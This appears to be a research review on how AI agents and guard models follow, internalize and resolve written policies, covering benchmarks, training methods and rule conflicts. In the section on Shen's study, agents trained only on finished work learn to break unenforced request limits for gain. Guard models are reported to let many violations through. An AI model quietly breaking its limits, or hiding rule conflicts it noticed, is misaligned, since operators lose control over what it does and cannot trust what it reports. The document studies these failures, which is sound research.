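Guard models do worse when several things change at once. PolicyGuard-4B was trained on browser records with one rule each, then judged database calls in a test that Shang and colleagues created. It let violations through in 32.5% of the familiar scenarios and 28.3% of the new ones. The untrained Qwen3-14B did better, though it is more than three times as large.

*AdaGuard* tests two trained guard models on each other's benchmarks. DynaBench consists of conversations. AdaptiveSafety, the benchmark made for AdaGuard, consists mainly of agents' records, with policies of up to 100 rules and cases that can break several of them. About half the cases in each benchmark are violations.

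| Model | Accuracy on DynaBench | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 76.8% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.2, with no special training | 83.1% | 76.1% |

Each trained model was 13 to 16 points less accurate on the other benchmark than on its own. Differences in difficulty explain some of this, since GPT-5.2 also scored lower on AdaptiveSafety. But AdaGuard-8B scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.2 on its own benchmark and 6 points lower on the other, so much of its advantage came from familiarity with its own benchmark. Operators choosing a guard model should therefore test it on their own policies and not rely on the developer's score.

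The training did teach the models something general. AdaGuard-8B was about 25 points more accurate on DynaBench than the fixed-category guard model it started from. Li and colleagues tested DynaGuard-4B, which had been trained on conversations, on PolicyGuardBench's agent records. It achieved an F1 score of 77.0, compared with 53.5 for Qwen3-4B without the guard training. GPT-4o scored 87.8 without any special training.

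*SafePyramid* (2026) found that nearly all models do worse on unfamiliar policy frameworks, and that small guard models are particularly weak at combining rules. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 23.6% when it read the whole policy and 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time, while GPT-5.5 gained only about one point from judging rules separately. However, separate checks can raise more false alarms, as they did in the study by Cisneros-Velarde.

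### Training an agent to respect changing limits

An agent has a stronger reason than a guard model to ignore a rule, because breaking the rule may help it finish its task. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) uses tasks where breaking the rule always helps. In one, an agent completes computing jobs and may send a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions state the limit, but nothing enforces it, and extra requests get more work done. The agent can still do an acceptable job within the limit.

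Shen used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version's reward depended only on the work done. The other's was

reward = V − λ · I

where V is the value of the work, I is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty, set to 1. In principle, complying is the best strategy whenever λ is larger than the gap between the best rule-breaking run and the best compliant one. If those runs are worth 0.9 and 0.7, any penalty above 0.2 is enough. The agent saw no examples of compliant behaviour and had to find it by trial and error.

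| Result on the outside-service task | Untrained | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished without a violation, low limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Lawfully used the extra allowance, higher limit | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Work done on a scale from 0 to 1, higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

When the limit rose, the agent trained with the penalty used the extra allowance and did more work than the untrained model, so it had not simply learned to send fewer requests. The agent trained on work alone became more productive but much less compliant. In a longer experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, yet by the end the agent broke the limit for gain in 97.9% of its attempts on restricted tasks. A developer who rewards only finished work could cause the same problem without noticing, because the agent's work improves.

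Shen then changed the requirements in several ways.

- **New wording and scope.** The training tasks set one overall limit on requests. With reworded limits, or a separate limit for each account, the agent trained with the penalty still committed fewer profitable violations than the untrained model.
- **A different kind of work.** Agents that had trained only on repairing software and reporting test results moved to a task about allocating resources. Profitable violations occurred in 27.4% of attempts after training with the penalty and 45.2% after training on work alone.
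- **Requirements that change during the task.** An owner might revise a validation rule after the agent has a passing report, so that the agent needs a new report before it publishes. Agents trained only on resource limits finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts with the penalty and 53.1% without it.
- **Combined requirements.** When the task combined changing evidence rules with permissions that the owner withdrew and later replaced, the advantage shrank to 10.9 points.
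- **Approvals that create new duties.** In another task, the reply that approved the work also changed what the agent had to do before publishing. The agent finished without a violation in 62.5% of attempts with the penalty and 27.1% without it.

The last four comparisons are with an agent that had learned in training to break limits, so part of each gap is damage that the penalty prevented rather than new skill. The instructions for each task also contain only a handful of requirements, far fewer than a 40-page handbook. Finally, the penalty depends on code that can detect every violation, which a developer can write for a limit on requests but not easily for a rule against giving medical advice.

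## Can a particular policy be trained into the model?

A model trained to follow any policy it is given still needs that policy in its prompt every time. Internalization removes this need by training one organization's policy into the model's weights. It has helped most with models that followed the policy poorly when it was in the prompt. In the most relevant study of agents, the stronger of two models did about as well, or slightly better, when it was given the policy in its prompt instead.

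### Cost and prompt caching

*Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a user's message typically has 50 to 200 tokens. An operator with a 50,000-token policy, about the longest in commercial use, therefore pays for at least 250 policy tokens for every token the user writes.

Prompt caching removes much of this cost. The provider stores the processed policy after the first call and charges less when later calls reuse it. The table shows what a 50,000-token policy costs at the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* as of December 1, 2026.

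| Cost of the policy per call | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without caching | $0.20 | $0.005 |
| First call, which stores the text for five minutes | $0.25 | $0.006 |
| Later call that reuses the stored text | $0.01 | $0.0005 |

Suppose an agent makes 17 calls to Opus 5.5 during a task, the average number of steps in HANDBOOK.md. Including the policy in every call costs $3.40 without caching, or $0.41 with caching if every call after the first can reuse the stored text. Training the policy into the model could save at most a cent on each of those later calls, so a $5,000 training project would need 500,000 of them to pay for itself. This is only a rough estimate, because operators don't get the weights of Opus 5.5, and running an open model on their own computers has different costs.

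Caching helps less when requests are so rare that the stored copy expires between them. It also doesn't make the model better at following the rules, which is the other reason to try training them into the model.

Removing the policy may also shorten the prompt less than expected. Liu, Wang and colleagues cut the prompt by up to 97.3% on their own generated tasks but by only 34.8% on τ-bench, where much of the input is not policy text.

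### Deliberative alignment and its successors

The first policies developers trained into models were general safety rules. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall safety rules and reason about them without seeing them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the basic method. Researchers label each request with a safety category and give it to a strong reasoning model along with the relevant rules. The strong model writes out its reasoning and a reply. The researchers then train another model on the request, the reasoning and the reply, without the rules.

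Other groups have since adapted the method to smaller models, and some have tried teaching the rules earlier in training. Between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026, *Model Spec Midtraining*) trained models on synthetic documents about the model's specification, the developer's written account of how the model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

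OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a related experiment. The effects of training on documents that showed aligned or misaligned behaviour tended to disappear after reasoning training, and the two kinds of document led to similar scores on the more realistic tests. An operator that trains a policy into a model should check that the model still follows the policy after any further training.

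Company policies are harder to train into a model than general safety rules, because the model can't infer their exact limits. The policies also change often, and each change requires new training data. Producing that data by hand is slow and expensive, so *SpecAlign* (2026) proposes generating it automatically from the written document.

### The context-distillation objective

Context distillation, in which a student without the policy learns to match a teacher that has it, is the most direct way to remove a text from the prompt. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the quantity that training reduces in a form equivalent to

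L(θ′) = average over (x, y) in D of KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

- c is the context, in this case the policy document.
- x is a request, and y is the teacher's answer to it. D is a set of such pairs. A language model usually writes the requests.
- θ stands for the original weights, which the teacher keeps. θ′ stands for the student's weights, which start out equal to θ and change during training.
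- p_θ(y | x, c) is the probability the teacher gives to answer y after reading the request and the policy. p_θ′(y | x) is the probability the student gives to the same answer after reading only the request.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

For a single token, the divergence between the teacher's probabilities P and the student's probabilities Q is

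KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum covers every possible token v. It is zero only when P and Q are identical.

Suppose someone asks how many days the invented shop allows for returning a working laptop. The teacher is given R2 and assigns "14" a probability of 0.95 and "30" a probability of 0.05. The student has only general information about what shops do and assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.2) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.8) ≈ 1.34. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence drops to about 0.02.

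This method doesn't need a set of correct answers, because the teacher supplies the training target. But if the teacher misreads a nested rule, the student learns the same mistake.

The student can also do badly after starting an answer in a way the teacher never would, because it hasn't been trained to recover. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong et al., 2026) therefore has the student write the answers during training. The teacher, with the instructions in its prompt, then gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer. The paper also swaps P and Q in the divergence, which penalizes the student for answers to which the teacher assigns low probability.

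They tested this on chat models with instructions for answering multiple-choice medical questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No instructions | Instructions in the prompt | Ordinary context distillation | Student writes the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

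Both kinds of distillation also beat the prompt when the same models judged whether online posts broke safety standards. The student had the same original weights as the prompted teacher and less information, but it had practised on thousands of similar questions, unlike the teacher, which is one likely reason it did better. The instructions gave general guidance rather than dozens of exact limits, so we can learn little from these results about whether a student would remember a refund rule.

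### Why worked examples alone are not enough

The simplest way to train a policy into an agent is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked examples. Each example includes a request, the correct reasoning and the correct tool calls, but not the policy itself. This takes a lot of data because each example shows only a small part of the policy.

For the invented shop, a refund on day 12 and a refusal on day 20 show only that the limit is somewhere between 12 and 19 days. Written reasoning in an example can state the limit, but it covers only the rules that apply to that example. An example about a working laptop doesn't have to mention the 90-day limit for defective items.

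Nested conditions make this worse. In the policies that Liu, Wang and colleagues generated with CC-Gen, a typical setting has five tasks, and each task requires five values. If every value depends on three nested yes-or-no checks, each value has up to eight branches, and the whole policy has up to 200 branches. One example shows five of them, but the agent has to know nearly all of them because one wrong value makes the whole task fail.

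With 5,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised Qwen2.5-32B's success rate to 0.80 on policies with a depth of 1, but only to 0.14 at a depth of 3. With 30,000 examples, the rate at depth 3 reached only 0.52. Few operators have thousands of cases with the correct reasoning written out.

### CAP-CPT: training on the rules first

Liu, Wang and colleagues reduced the amount of data needed with category-aware policy continued pretraining (CAP-CPT), which has four steps.

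1. **Sort the rules.** The model that will undergo training reads the policy, lists the tasks it covers and splits it into separate rules. It labels each one as a fact, a rule of conduct, a simple condition or a nested condition, and notes which tasks it applies to.
2. **Generate data for each type.** The model writes paraphrases of every rule, along with questions and answers about it. For rules of conduct, it also writes examples of an agent behaving correctly. For conditions, it makes up cases and works them out. With the airline's baggage rule, it can take many customers and bookings from the database and calculate the fee for each.
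3. **Continue pretraining.** The researchers train the model on all of this text, mixed with the worked examples. The model learns to predict every token, including the statements of the rules.
4. **Apply SFT.** The model then trains on the worked examples alone, which teach it to complete tasks.

An identifier such as "#Policy-1356X" replaces the policy throughout. In use, the operator's software would pick the identifier and put it in the prompt, so one model could hold several policies.

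The table shows success rates for agents with five-task policies and 30,000 worked examples.

| Model and depth of the rules | Policy in the prompt | SFT alone | CAP-CPT, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth 1 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth 2 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth 3 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B, depth 1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B, depth 2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
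| Qwen3-32B, depth 3 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

CAP-CPT beat SFT alone in every row, and by more when there was less data. At depth 3, Qwen2.5-32B reached 0.63 with 5,000 examples, more than SFT alone achieved with 30,000. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 highlights gains of up to 41% and 22% over SFT alone on Qwen3-32B, but that model still did better at every depth when it was given the policy to read.

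Tests on Qwen3-32B at depth 3 suggest that both the generated data and the training method contributed. The full method had a success rate of 0.47. Using the same data for SFT, without continued pretraining, gave 0.42. Leaving out the invented cases, which were meant to teach the hardest rules, reduced the rate only to 0.44. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences are uncertain.

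On τ-bench, the researchers had only 500 training tasks. Qwen3-32B solved 282 of them with the policy in its prompt, and those solutions became the worked examples. In the test, the agent received each customer's complete request at the start, without the usual conversation. It succeeded on 26.96% of tasks with the policy in its prompt, 23.48% after SFT alone and 28.70% after the full method. These percentages match 31, 27 and 33 successes out of 115 tasks. The full method therefore solved two more tasks than prompting, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

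Qwen3-32B got better at tasks but worse at answering questions about the policy. It scored 0.76 out of 1 on those questions with the policy in its prompt, 0.59 after CAP-CPT and SFT on 1,000 examples, and 0.13 after SFT on 30,000 examples. An agent trained this way might calculate baggage fees correctly but misstate the baggage rules to a customer who asks, and Air Canada had to pay for that kind of mistake.

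### TriMPI: adding reinforcement learning

SFT teaches a model to copy correct reasoning. Reinforcement learning also lets it learn from its own failures, but only if some of its attempts succeed. A model without a complicated policy in its context may fail every time, and under GRPO it learns nothing from a case where every answer gets the same reward.

Wang, Liu and colleagues designed TriMPI to train a policy into assistants that handle images as well as text. It has three stages: continued pretraining on the policy and worked examples, supervised fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning with a step called PolicyRollout. For each request, PolicyRollout has the model write one set of answers without the policy and another with the policy in its prompt. It scores both sets together, then trains the model as if it had written all the answers without the policy.

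Suppose a model fails all eight attempts without the policy but gets two of eight right with it. The average reward over all 16 attempts is 0.125, and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each correct answer gets a score of about 2.65, and each wrong one gets about −0.38. Training makes the two correct answers more likely, even though the model would hardly ever have found them without the policy.

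The researchers tested TriMPI on two kinds of policy. One is a decision tree with six layers of questions about a picture of coloured shapes, such as whether it contains a red cube. In a harder version, the policy includes example images. The other has 24 rules for using 13 tools, and some of the rules depend on who the user is. The assistant gives one answer or makes one tool call, so these tests don't cover long tasks. The table shows percentage scores.

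| Model and method | Decision tree, text only | Decision tree with images | Tool rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, policy in the prompt | 13.2 | 5.7 | 21.5 |
| SFT with reasoning | 17.8 | 14.3 | 54.5 |
| Continued pretraining, then SFT | 22.8 | 27.1 | 65.5 |
| Continued pretraining, SFT and GRPO | 55.9 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| The same with PolicyRollout | 65.9 | 84.7 | 81.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, policy in the prompt | 90.1 | 77.8 | 56.0 |

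Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on the decision trees and from SFT on the tool rules. PolicyRollout added 10 points on the text-only tree and less elsewhere. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the text-only score reached 77.8, well below Claude Sonnet 4's. The small model beat Claude on the other two policies, but it had been trained on similar cases and Claude had not.

TriMPI also made the model's reasoning more faithful to the policy. After SFT alone, the model often referred to sections of the decision tree that didn't exist. TriMPI reduced the average difference between the sections the model cited and those in correct reasoning by about 82%. GRPO without the other additions barely changed this difference.

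TriMPI depends on a program that can check each answer. Checking is easy when the correct answer is a particular tool call, but harder when a rule requires tact or forbids medical advice. TriMPI also requires a new training run for each policy.

### Doc-to-LoRA: turning a document into weights

Charakorn and colleagues, most of them at Sakana AI, tried to avoid the separate training run. Their system, released in February 2026, uses a second network that reads a document once and produces a small change to the model's weights.

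The change is a LoRA adapter, a compact kind of weight update. A model stores much of what it has learned in large tables of numbers called matrices. The adapter leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + αBA

α sets the size of the change. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 32,000.

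The second network, called a hypernetwork, learned to produce A and B by training on about 3.2 million passages. It used the context-distillation objective, but training adjusted the hypernetwork so that its adapters work for many documents, whereas ordinary context distillation adjusts the student's weights for a single document. For a long text, the hypernetwork makes an adapter for each section and joins the adapters.

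After that training, the hypernetwork can process a new document in less than a second. Ordinary context distillation with 100 practice questions took more than ten minutes per passage and was less accurate. On short passages, a 2-billion-parameter model with an adapter achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. For longer documents, the figure was about 86% on one test but about 50% on two others.

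The adapter also saves memory. Reading a 128,000-token text took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, while a model with the adapter needed less than 50 megabytes. Prompt caching doesn't save this memory, because the model still has to keep the processed text in memory while it answers.

Charakorn and colleagues tested the system on facts, not on compliance with rules. Their model had to find a four-digit number hidden in a long text and answer questions about passages. In one test, ROPES, the model had to apply background information to a new situation, which is closer to following a policy. The adapter preserved about 91% of the original score on that test. But none of the tests involved a list of exceptions or an agent that had to withhold an action. A shop would also need a model to recall its refund limit more than four times out of five.

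The adapters also interfered with the model's other knowledge. When the researchers turned the sentence "You are a useful assistant" into an adapter, the model's score on unrelated questions roughly halved. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, and suggest adding unrelated questions to its training.

Several groups have since applied the idea to instructions. *Parametric Skills* (2026) generates adapters from written descriptions of software engineering skills, and *LatentSkill* (2026) does the same for a wider range of agent skills. *vSFT* (2026) uses a similar network to let an agent update its weights after spoken or written feedback from a supervisor.

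*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) comes closest to testing written rules. Its hypernetwork takes descriptions of safety policies on subjects such as privacy and misinformation as input, and an operator can switch each policy on or off. With all the policies on, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model responded safely to 97.6% of harmful requests, compared with 93.6% when the policies were in its prompt. It also used an average of 577 tokens per request, compared with 2,082 when prompted. The tests included new combinations of policies, but only from the same fixed set, so the results don't show whether the hypernetwork could handle a newly written rule.

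### Internalized and in-context policies compared

The table sorts direct comparisons from these studies by how well the model did with the text in its prompt. The last column shows the best internalized result.

| Model and task | In the prompt | Internalized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, generated policies at depth 3 | 1% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text-only decision trees | 13% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B, τ-bench | 27% | 29% |
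| Qwen3-32B, generated policies at depth 3 | 53% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical instructions | 66% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical instructions | 72% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B, generated policies at depth 1 | 82% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, safety policies | 94% | 98% |

Models that could hardly use the policy when they read it gained the most. Qwen3-32B gained little or nothing, even on τ-bench, where it had plenty of room to improve but few training examples. After the same training at depth 3, the older and weaker Qwen2.5-32B ended up well ahead of Qwen3-32B. Copying examples written by people may have disrupted the way of reasoning Qwen3-32B had already learned. On τ-bench, SFT on the model's own solutions lowered its score by only 3.5 points, which fits this explanation, but a difference of four tasks is weak evidence.

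These comparisons also favour internalization, because only the internalized models were trained on similar tasks. A fairer test would include a second copy of the model, trained on the same examples but with the policy left in its prompt. None of the comparisons in the table includes such a model, so some of the gains may come from training on the tasks rather than from having the rules in the weights.

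No one has published such a comparison for the strongest current models. Most operators can't change those models' weights, so they have to choose between a strong model that reads the policy and a weaker one that has internalized it. On the text-only decision trees, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 12 points higher when it read the policy than the best model that had internalized it.

Training a policy into a model looks most useful for an operator that has to run a small open model, handles a very large number of similar requests and can check the answers automatically. The policy should also be stable, because models trained this way often fail to follow a replacement rule. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that even showing such a model the original text again often makes it less accurate.

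## What do models do when rules conflict or leave a gap?

A model will meet cases where the rules don't give one clear answer, whether it reads its policy or has it in its weights. Current models judge single rules fairly reliably, but they usually get at least one rule wrong in a policy with many exceptions and conditions. Where the text is ambiguous, a model can decide the same case differently on two attempts.

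Four situations call for different responses.

- One rule is an exception to another. The model should apply the exception and drop only what it replaces.
- Two rules contradict each other, and the document doesn't establish which one wins. No action complies with both, so someone has to choose.
- The text is ambiguous or doesn't cover the case. The model has to interpret it or ask.
- The rules are clear, but someone asks for something they forbid. The model should refuse, or follow the policy's procedure for such requests.

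### An exception that leaves another rule in force

Suppose a customer returns a defective $250 tablet to the invented shop on day 40, under version 1 of the policy. R3's 90-day limit for defective items overrides the shorter limits in R1 and R2, so the return is in time.

R3 changes only the time limit. The refund is over $200, so R4 still requires a manager's written approval. The agent should confirm the defect, ask for approval and hold the refund until it arrives.

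An agent given all four rules could still treat R3 as a general waiver for defective items and pay $250 without approval. The policy also doesn't label R3 as an exception to R2, so the agent must infer this from the words "of any type".

### Exceptions and conditions in SafePyramid

*SafePyramid*, released in June 2026, tests this skill in guard models and in general models that act as guards. The model reads a written policy and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then lists every rule the chatbot broke. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations on ten subjects, such as privacy and fraud. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, which makes 3,000 policies with 61,699 distinct rules.

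At level 0, the model can judge each rule separately. About half the rules are distractors, which concern the topic of the conversation but don't apply to anything the chatbot did.

Level 1 keeps those rules and adds exception rules and conditional rules. In one case, a chatbot advises a user on using a named person's social media posts without making clear that this isn't legal advice, which would normally break a rule. But the user has a deadline and an editor pressing for results, which triggers an exception. The exception waives the rule and requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until they have legal clearance. The chatbot doesn't, so the correct answer includes the exception rule and leaves out the original one.

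Level 2 rewrites the policy around an invented framework with its own concepts and terms, so a model has to learn the framework from the text and can't rely on what it already knows about privacy or fraud.

The table shows how often three models listed exactly the right rules.

| Level | Rules per policy | Broken rules per case | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
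| 0: separate rules | 16.1 | 5.5 | 54.0% | 58.1% | 38.6% |
| 1: exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 6.3 | 35.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% |
| 2: invented framework | 33.0 | 6.8 | 12.9% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

Even at level 2, a policy and its conversation average only about 4,300 tokens, so length can't explain the failures.

The scoring explains some of them. One missing or extra rule makes the whole answer wrong. *SafePyramid* also reports a softer score, which accepts an answer at strictness τ if

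max(FP, FN) ≤ ⌊(1 − τ) × G⌋

G is the number of rules the chatbot broke, FN is the number of those the model missed, FP is the number it wrongly listed as broken, and the brackets mean rounding down. The score averages the results for τ = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. If the chatbot broke six rules and the model's only error was missing one, the answer passes at 0.7 and 0.8 and gets half marks. On this measure GPT-5.5 scored 70.7, 56.8 and 32.9 at the three levels.

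If GPT-5.5 judged every rule independently and with equal reliability, its exact scores would imply that it got about 96% of rules right at levels 0 and 1 and 94% at level 2. Its drop from 54.0% to 35.3% could therefore come just from having more rules to judge. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the same rough calculation gives 94% at level 0 and 87% at level 1, so exceptions and conditions evidently do make the smaller model less accurate.

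These averages combine different kinds of rule, and at level 1, exception rules caused most of the errors for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't fit.

GPT-5.5's exact score at level 1 rose from 35.3% to 51.5% when it judged one rule at a time and the researchers had already gathered the parts of the policy that affected that rule. At level 0, its score fell from 54.0% to 47.8%. Much of the difficulty at level 1 therefore seems to be finding out which rules affect each other. An operator can do some of that work in advance by writing each exception next to the rule it changes.

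More reasoning also helped with the harder policies. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from low to the maximum added 5.5 points to its softer score at level 1 and 14.5 points at level 2, but made little difference at level 0. On a sample of 900 cases, running Claude Opus 4.7 inside the coding agent Claude Code raised its exact score at level 1 from 33.3% to 41.1%.

Language models helped build the test, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Grok 4.1 wrote the conversations, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote the policies for one level. The three models that hadn't written a policy then voted on which of its rules the chatbot had broken. Experts who checked a random sample agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. But if 1% of the labels are wrong, about a quarter of the level 1 cases contain at least one error, and a model that judged those cases correctly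 would be marked wrong on them.

The scores also leave out cases that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since.

### Contradictions between documents

Unlike exceptions, which are usually deliberate, contradictions tend to arise by accident when different people revise different documents at different times. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts two clauses as contradictory if both apply to some situation and no course of action can satisfy both. A university can have a stricter leave policy for temporary staff than for faculty without contradiction, because the two policies never apply to the same person.

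Finding contradictions is hard because there are so many pairs of clauses to compare. One collection in the study has 1,755 clauses, or about 1.5 million pairs. The researchers' system narrows these down in four steps.

1. A language model adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and whom it covers.
2. The model also invents a clause that would contradict the original. Software uses both texts to pick the 25 clauses most likely to conflict with it.
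3. A small model screens the resulting pairs and keeps any that might be contradictory.
4. A stronger model rereads each remaining pair with five clauses of context on either side, then confirms or rejects it.

Context matters when checking for contradictions because an exception often comes right after the rule it changes. In one study, researchers planted 100 contradictions in a local government's HR documents. Given only the two clauses in each pair, GPT-5.1 found 81 of the contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. Given the surrounding clauses as well, it found 76 and raised only 5. Across the models tested, the detection system found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a single document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents.

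Simply giving a model a whole document and asking for its contradictions worked badly. Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick found most of the planted contradictions but raised seven or eight false alarms for each.

Planted contradictions may be easier to spot than real ones. The system also found five that nobody had planted, three in the University of South Florida's HR rules and two in the US Defense Department's policies for civilian staff.

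- Two university policies require different forms for reporting discrimination.
- One university regulation denies employees without permanent status the right to contest a dismissal. Another lets them file a grievance if the university misapplies a regulation.
- University employees must be in pay status to receive any pay increase, but those returning from unpaid leave are due the mandatory increases they missed.
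- Two Defense Department volumes set different performance ratings as the condition for a bonus.
- One Defense Department volume gives people on a re-employment list priority over military spouses. Another requires managers to choose a military spouse who is among the best-qualified candidates.

The researchers checked all five conflicts against the original documents, but a lawyer might reconcile some of them. The rule on returning from unpaid leave, for example, could be an intended exception to the rule on pay status. An agent can't always tell an unmarked exception from a mistake, so it should report the conflict to someone who can.

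Agents may not point out conflicts unless told to. A 2025 study by Kurfalı, cited by As Sami and colleagues, found that models given contradictory information tend to choose one side confidently without mentioning the conflict.

### Fixed orders of precedence

An operator can also decide in advance which rule takes precedence. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that checks an agent's actions against formal rules. Each rule can allow an action, deny it, or hold it until a person approves. When several rules match, the software compares them in a fixed order.

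1. The rule with the highest priority number wins.
2. Among rules of equal priority, "deny" beats "approve", and "approve" beats "allow".
3. If rules are still tied, the more specific one wins.
4. If that doesn't settle it, the software compares the rules' versions.

If no rule matches, the software denies the action. This procedure always gives the same answer for the same request, but any of its steps can produce a wrong answer.

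When several rules apply, choosing the one with the highest priority can mean choosing one that fits the case poorly. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sends each question to a specialized model. A question about quantum tunnelling scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. Both scores pass the threshold of 0.5, but the mathematics rule has the higher priority, so the question goes to the mathematics model instead of the science model. The same could happen with a company policy that relies on a classifier to identify requests for medical advice. Software can detect conflicts in advance when every condition is exact, like a dollar limit, but generally not when a condition depends on a classifier's output.

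If "deny" always comes first, an exception that permits something has no effect. Suppose each of the shop's time limits allows a refund before the deadline and denies it afterwards, and all four rules have equal priority. For the defective tablet on day 40, R1 and R2 deny the refund, R3 allows it and R4 requires approval, so the result is "deny", which is wrong.

No change to the priorities solves the problem. R3 has to rank above R1 and R2, or the shop will refuse the tablet. R4 has to rank at least as high as R3, or the shop will pay without approval. But then R4 also ranks above R2, so if a customer returns a *working* $250 tablet on day 40, the software sends the refund to a manager for approval instead of refusing it. The shop has to rewrite R1 and R2 so that they cover only items without defects. All four rules can then have the same priority, and the order of effects gives the right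 answer for both tablets.

In this design, any rules still tied after the second step have the same effect, so specificity and version can change only details, such as who has to give approval. Relying on them more would cause problems. For example, R2 covers all electronics and R3 covers all defective items, so neither is simply a narrower version of the other. A program that compared item types would wrongly give R2 priority because R2 names a type while R3 covers any type.

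Always following the newest text would also give the wrong result at the shop. Version 2 of the policy extends R2's limit to 21 days and leaves R3 unchanged, so the newer 21-day limit would override R3's older 90-day limit for defective electronics, which nobody intended.

### Ambiguous rules

Amazon's return policy accepts items in "unused condition", but it may not be obvious whether headphones tried on once are unused. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl et al., 2026) used ambiguities like this to test customer-service agents. It combined each of 40 return requests that depend on an unclear part of the policy with ten simulated customers, making 400 scenarios. A conversation could end in a full or partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, a transfer to a human, or the customer giving up.

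GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B each handled every scenario. All four reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different outcome in 13.3%.

Results also varied when the same model was run again on the same scenario. Two runs ended the same way 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.2%, because two results are more likely to match than four. Still, much of the disagreement between models could come from the same randomness that appears within each one. For an operator, this means two customers with identical cases may get different answers.

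Things that should be irrelevant also affected the outcome. In all four models, agents instructed to be very helpful refused fewer returns than agents instructed to be direct. Extraverted and neurotic customers did slightly better than others, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.11.

Two human annotators who read ten of the tasks also often disagreed about which outcomes were reasonable, so a better model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The agents' average score for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale when the researchers gave them a definite rule for each ambiguity. A language model gave those scores, and human raters agreed with each other on the exact score only 23% of the time. Conversations that ended with a transfer to a human were among those that followed the policy most closely.

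### Learning what the organization meant

Even a clear rule can produce a result the organization doesn't want. Choi and colleagues examined τ-bench tasks that four strong models kept failing and found three kinds of policy gap.

| Kind of gap | Written rule | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | Travel insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons. | It also covers other unforeseen circumstances. |
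| Missing exception | Customers can exchange an item only for a different option of the same product. | A customer with a defective item can get an identical one. |
| False link | Customers can get compensation for a delayed flight if they want to change or cancel it. | They can get it whether or not they want to change anything. |

Their system, PolicyBank, lets an agent learn from testers' corrections before it deals with real customers, without changing the agent's weights. It keeps a written memory with an entry for each thing the agent can do, such as cancelling an insured flight. Each entry covers when it applies, what to check, who is eligible and how to proceed. The agent looks up entries during a conversation. Afterwards, a tester marks the result as right or wrong and explains what should have happened. A second model compares this feedback with the record of the conversation, then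 adds an entry, revises one or leaves the memory unchanged.

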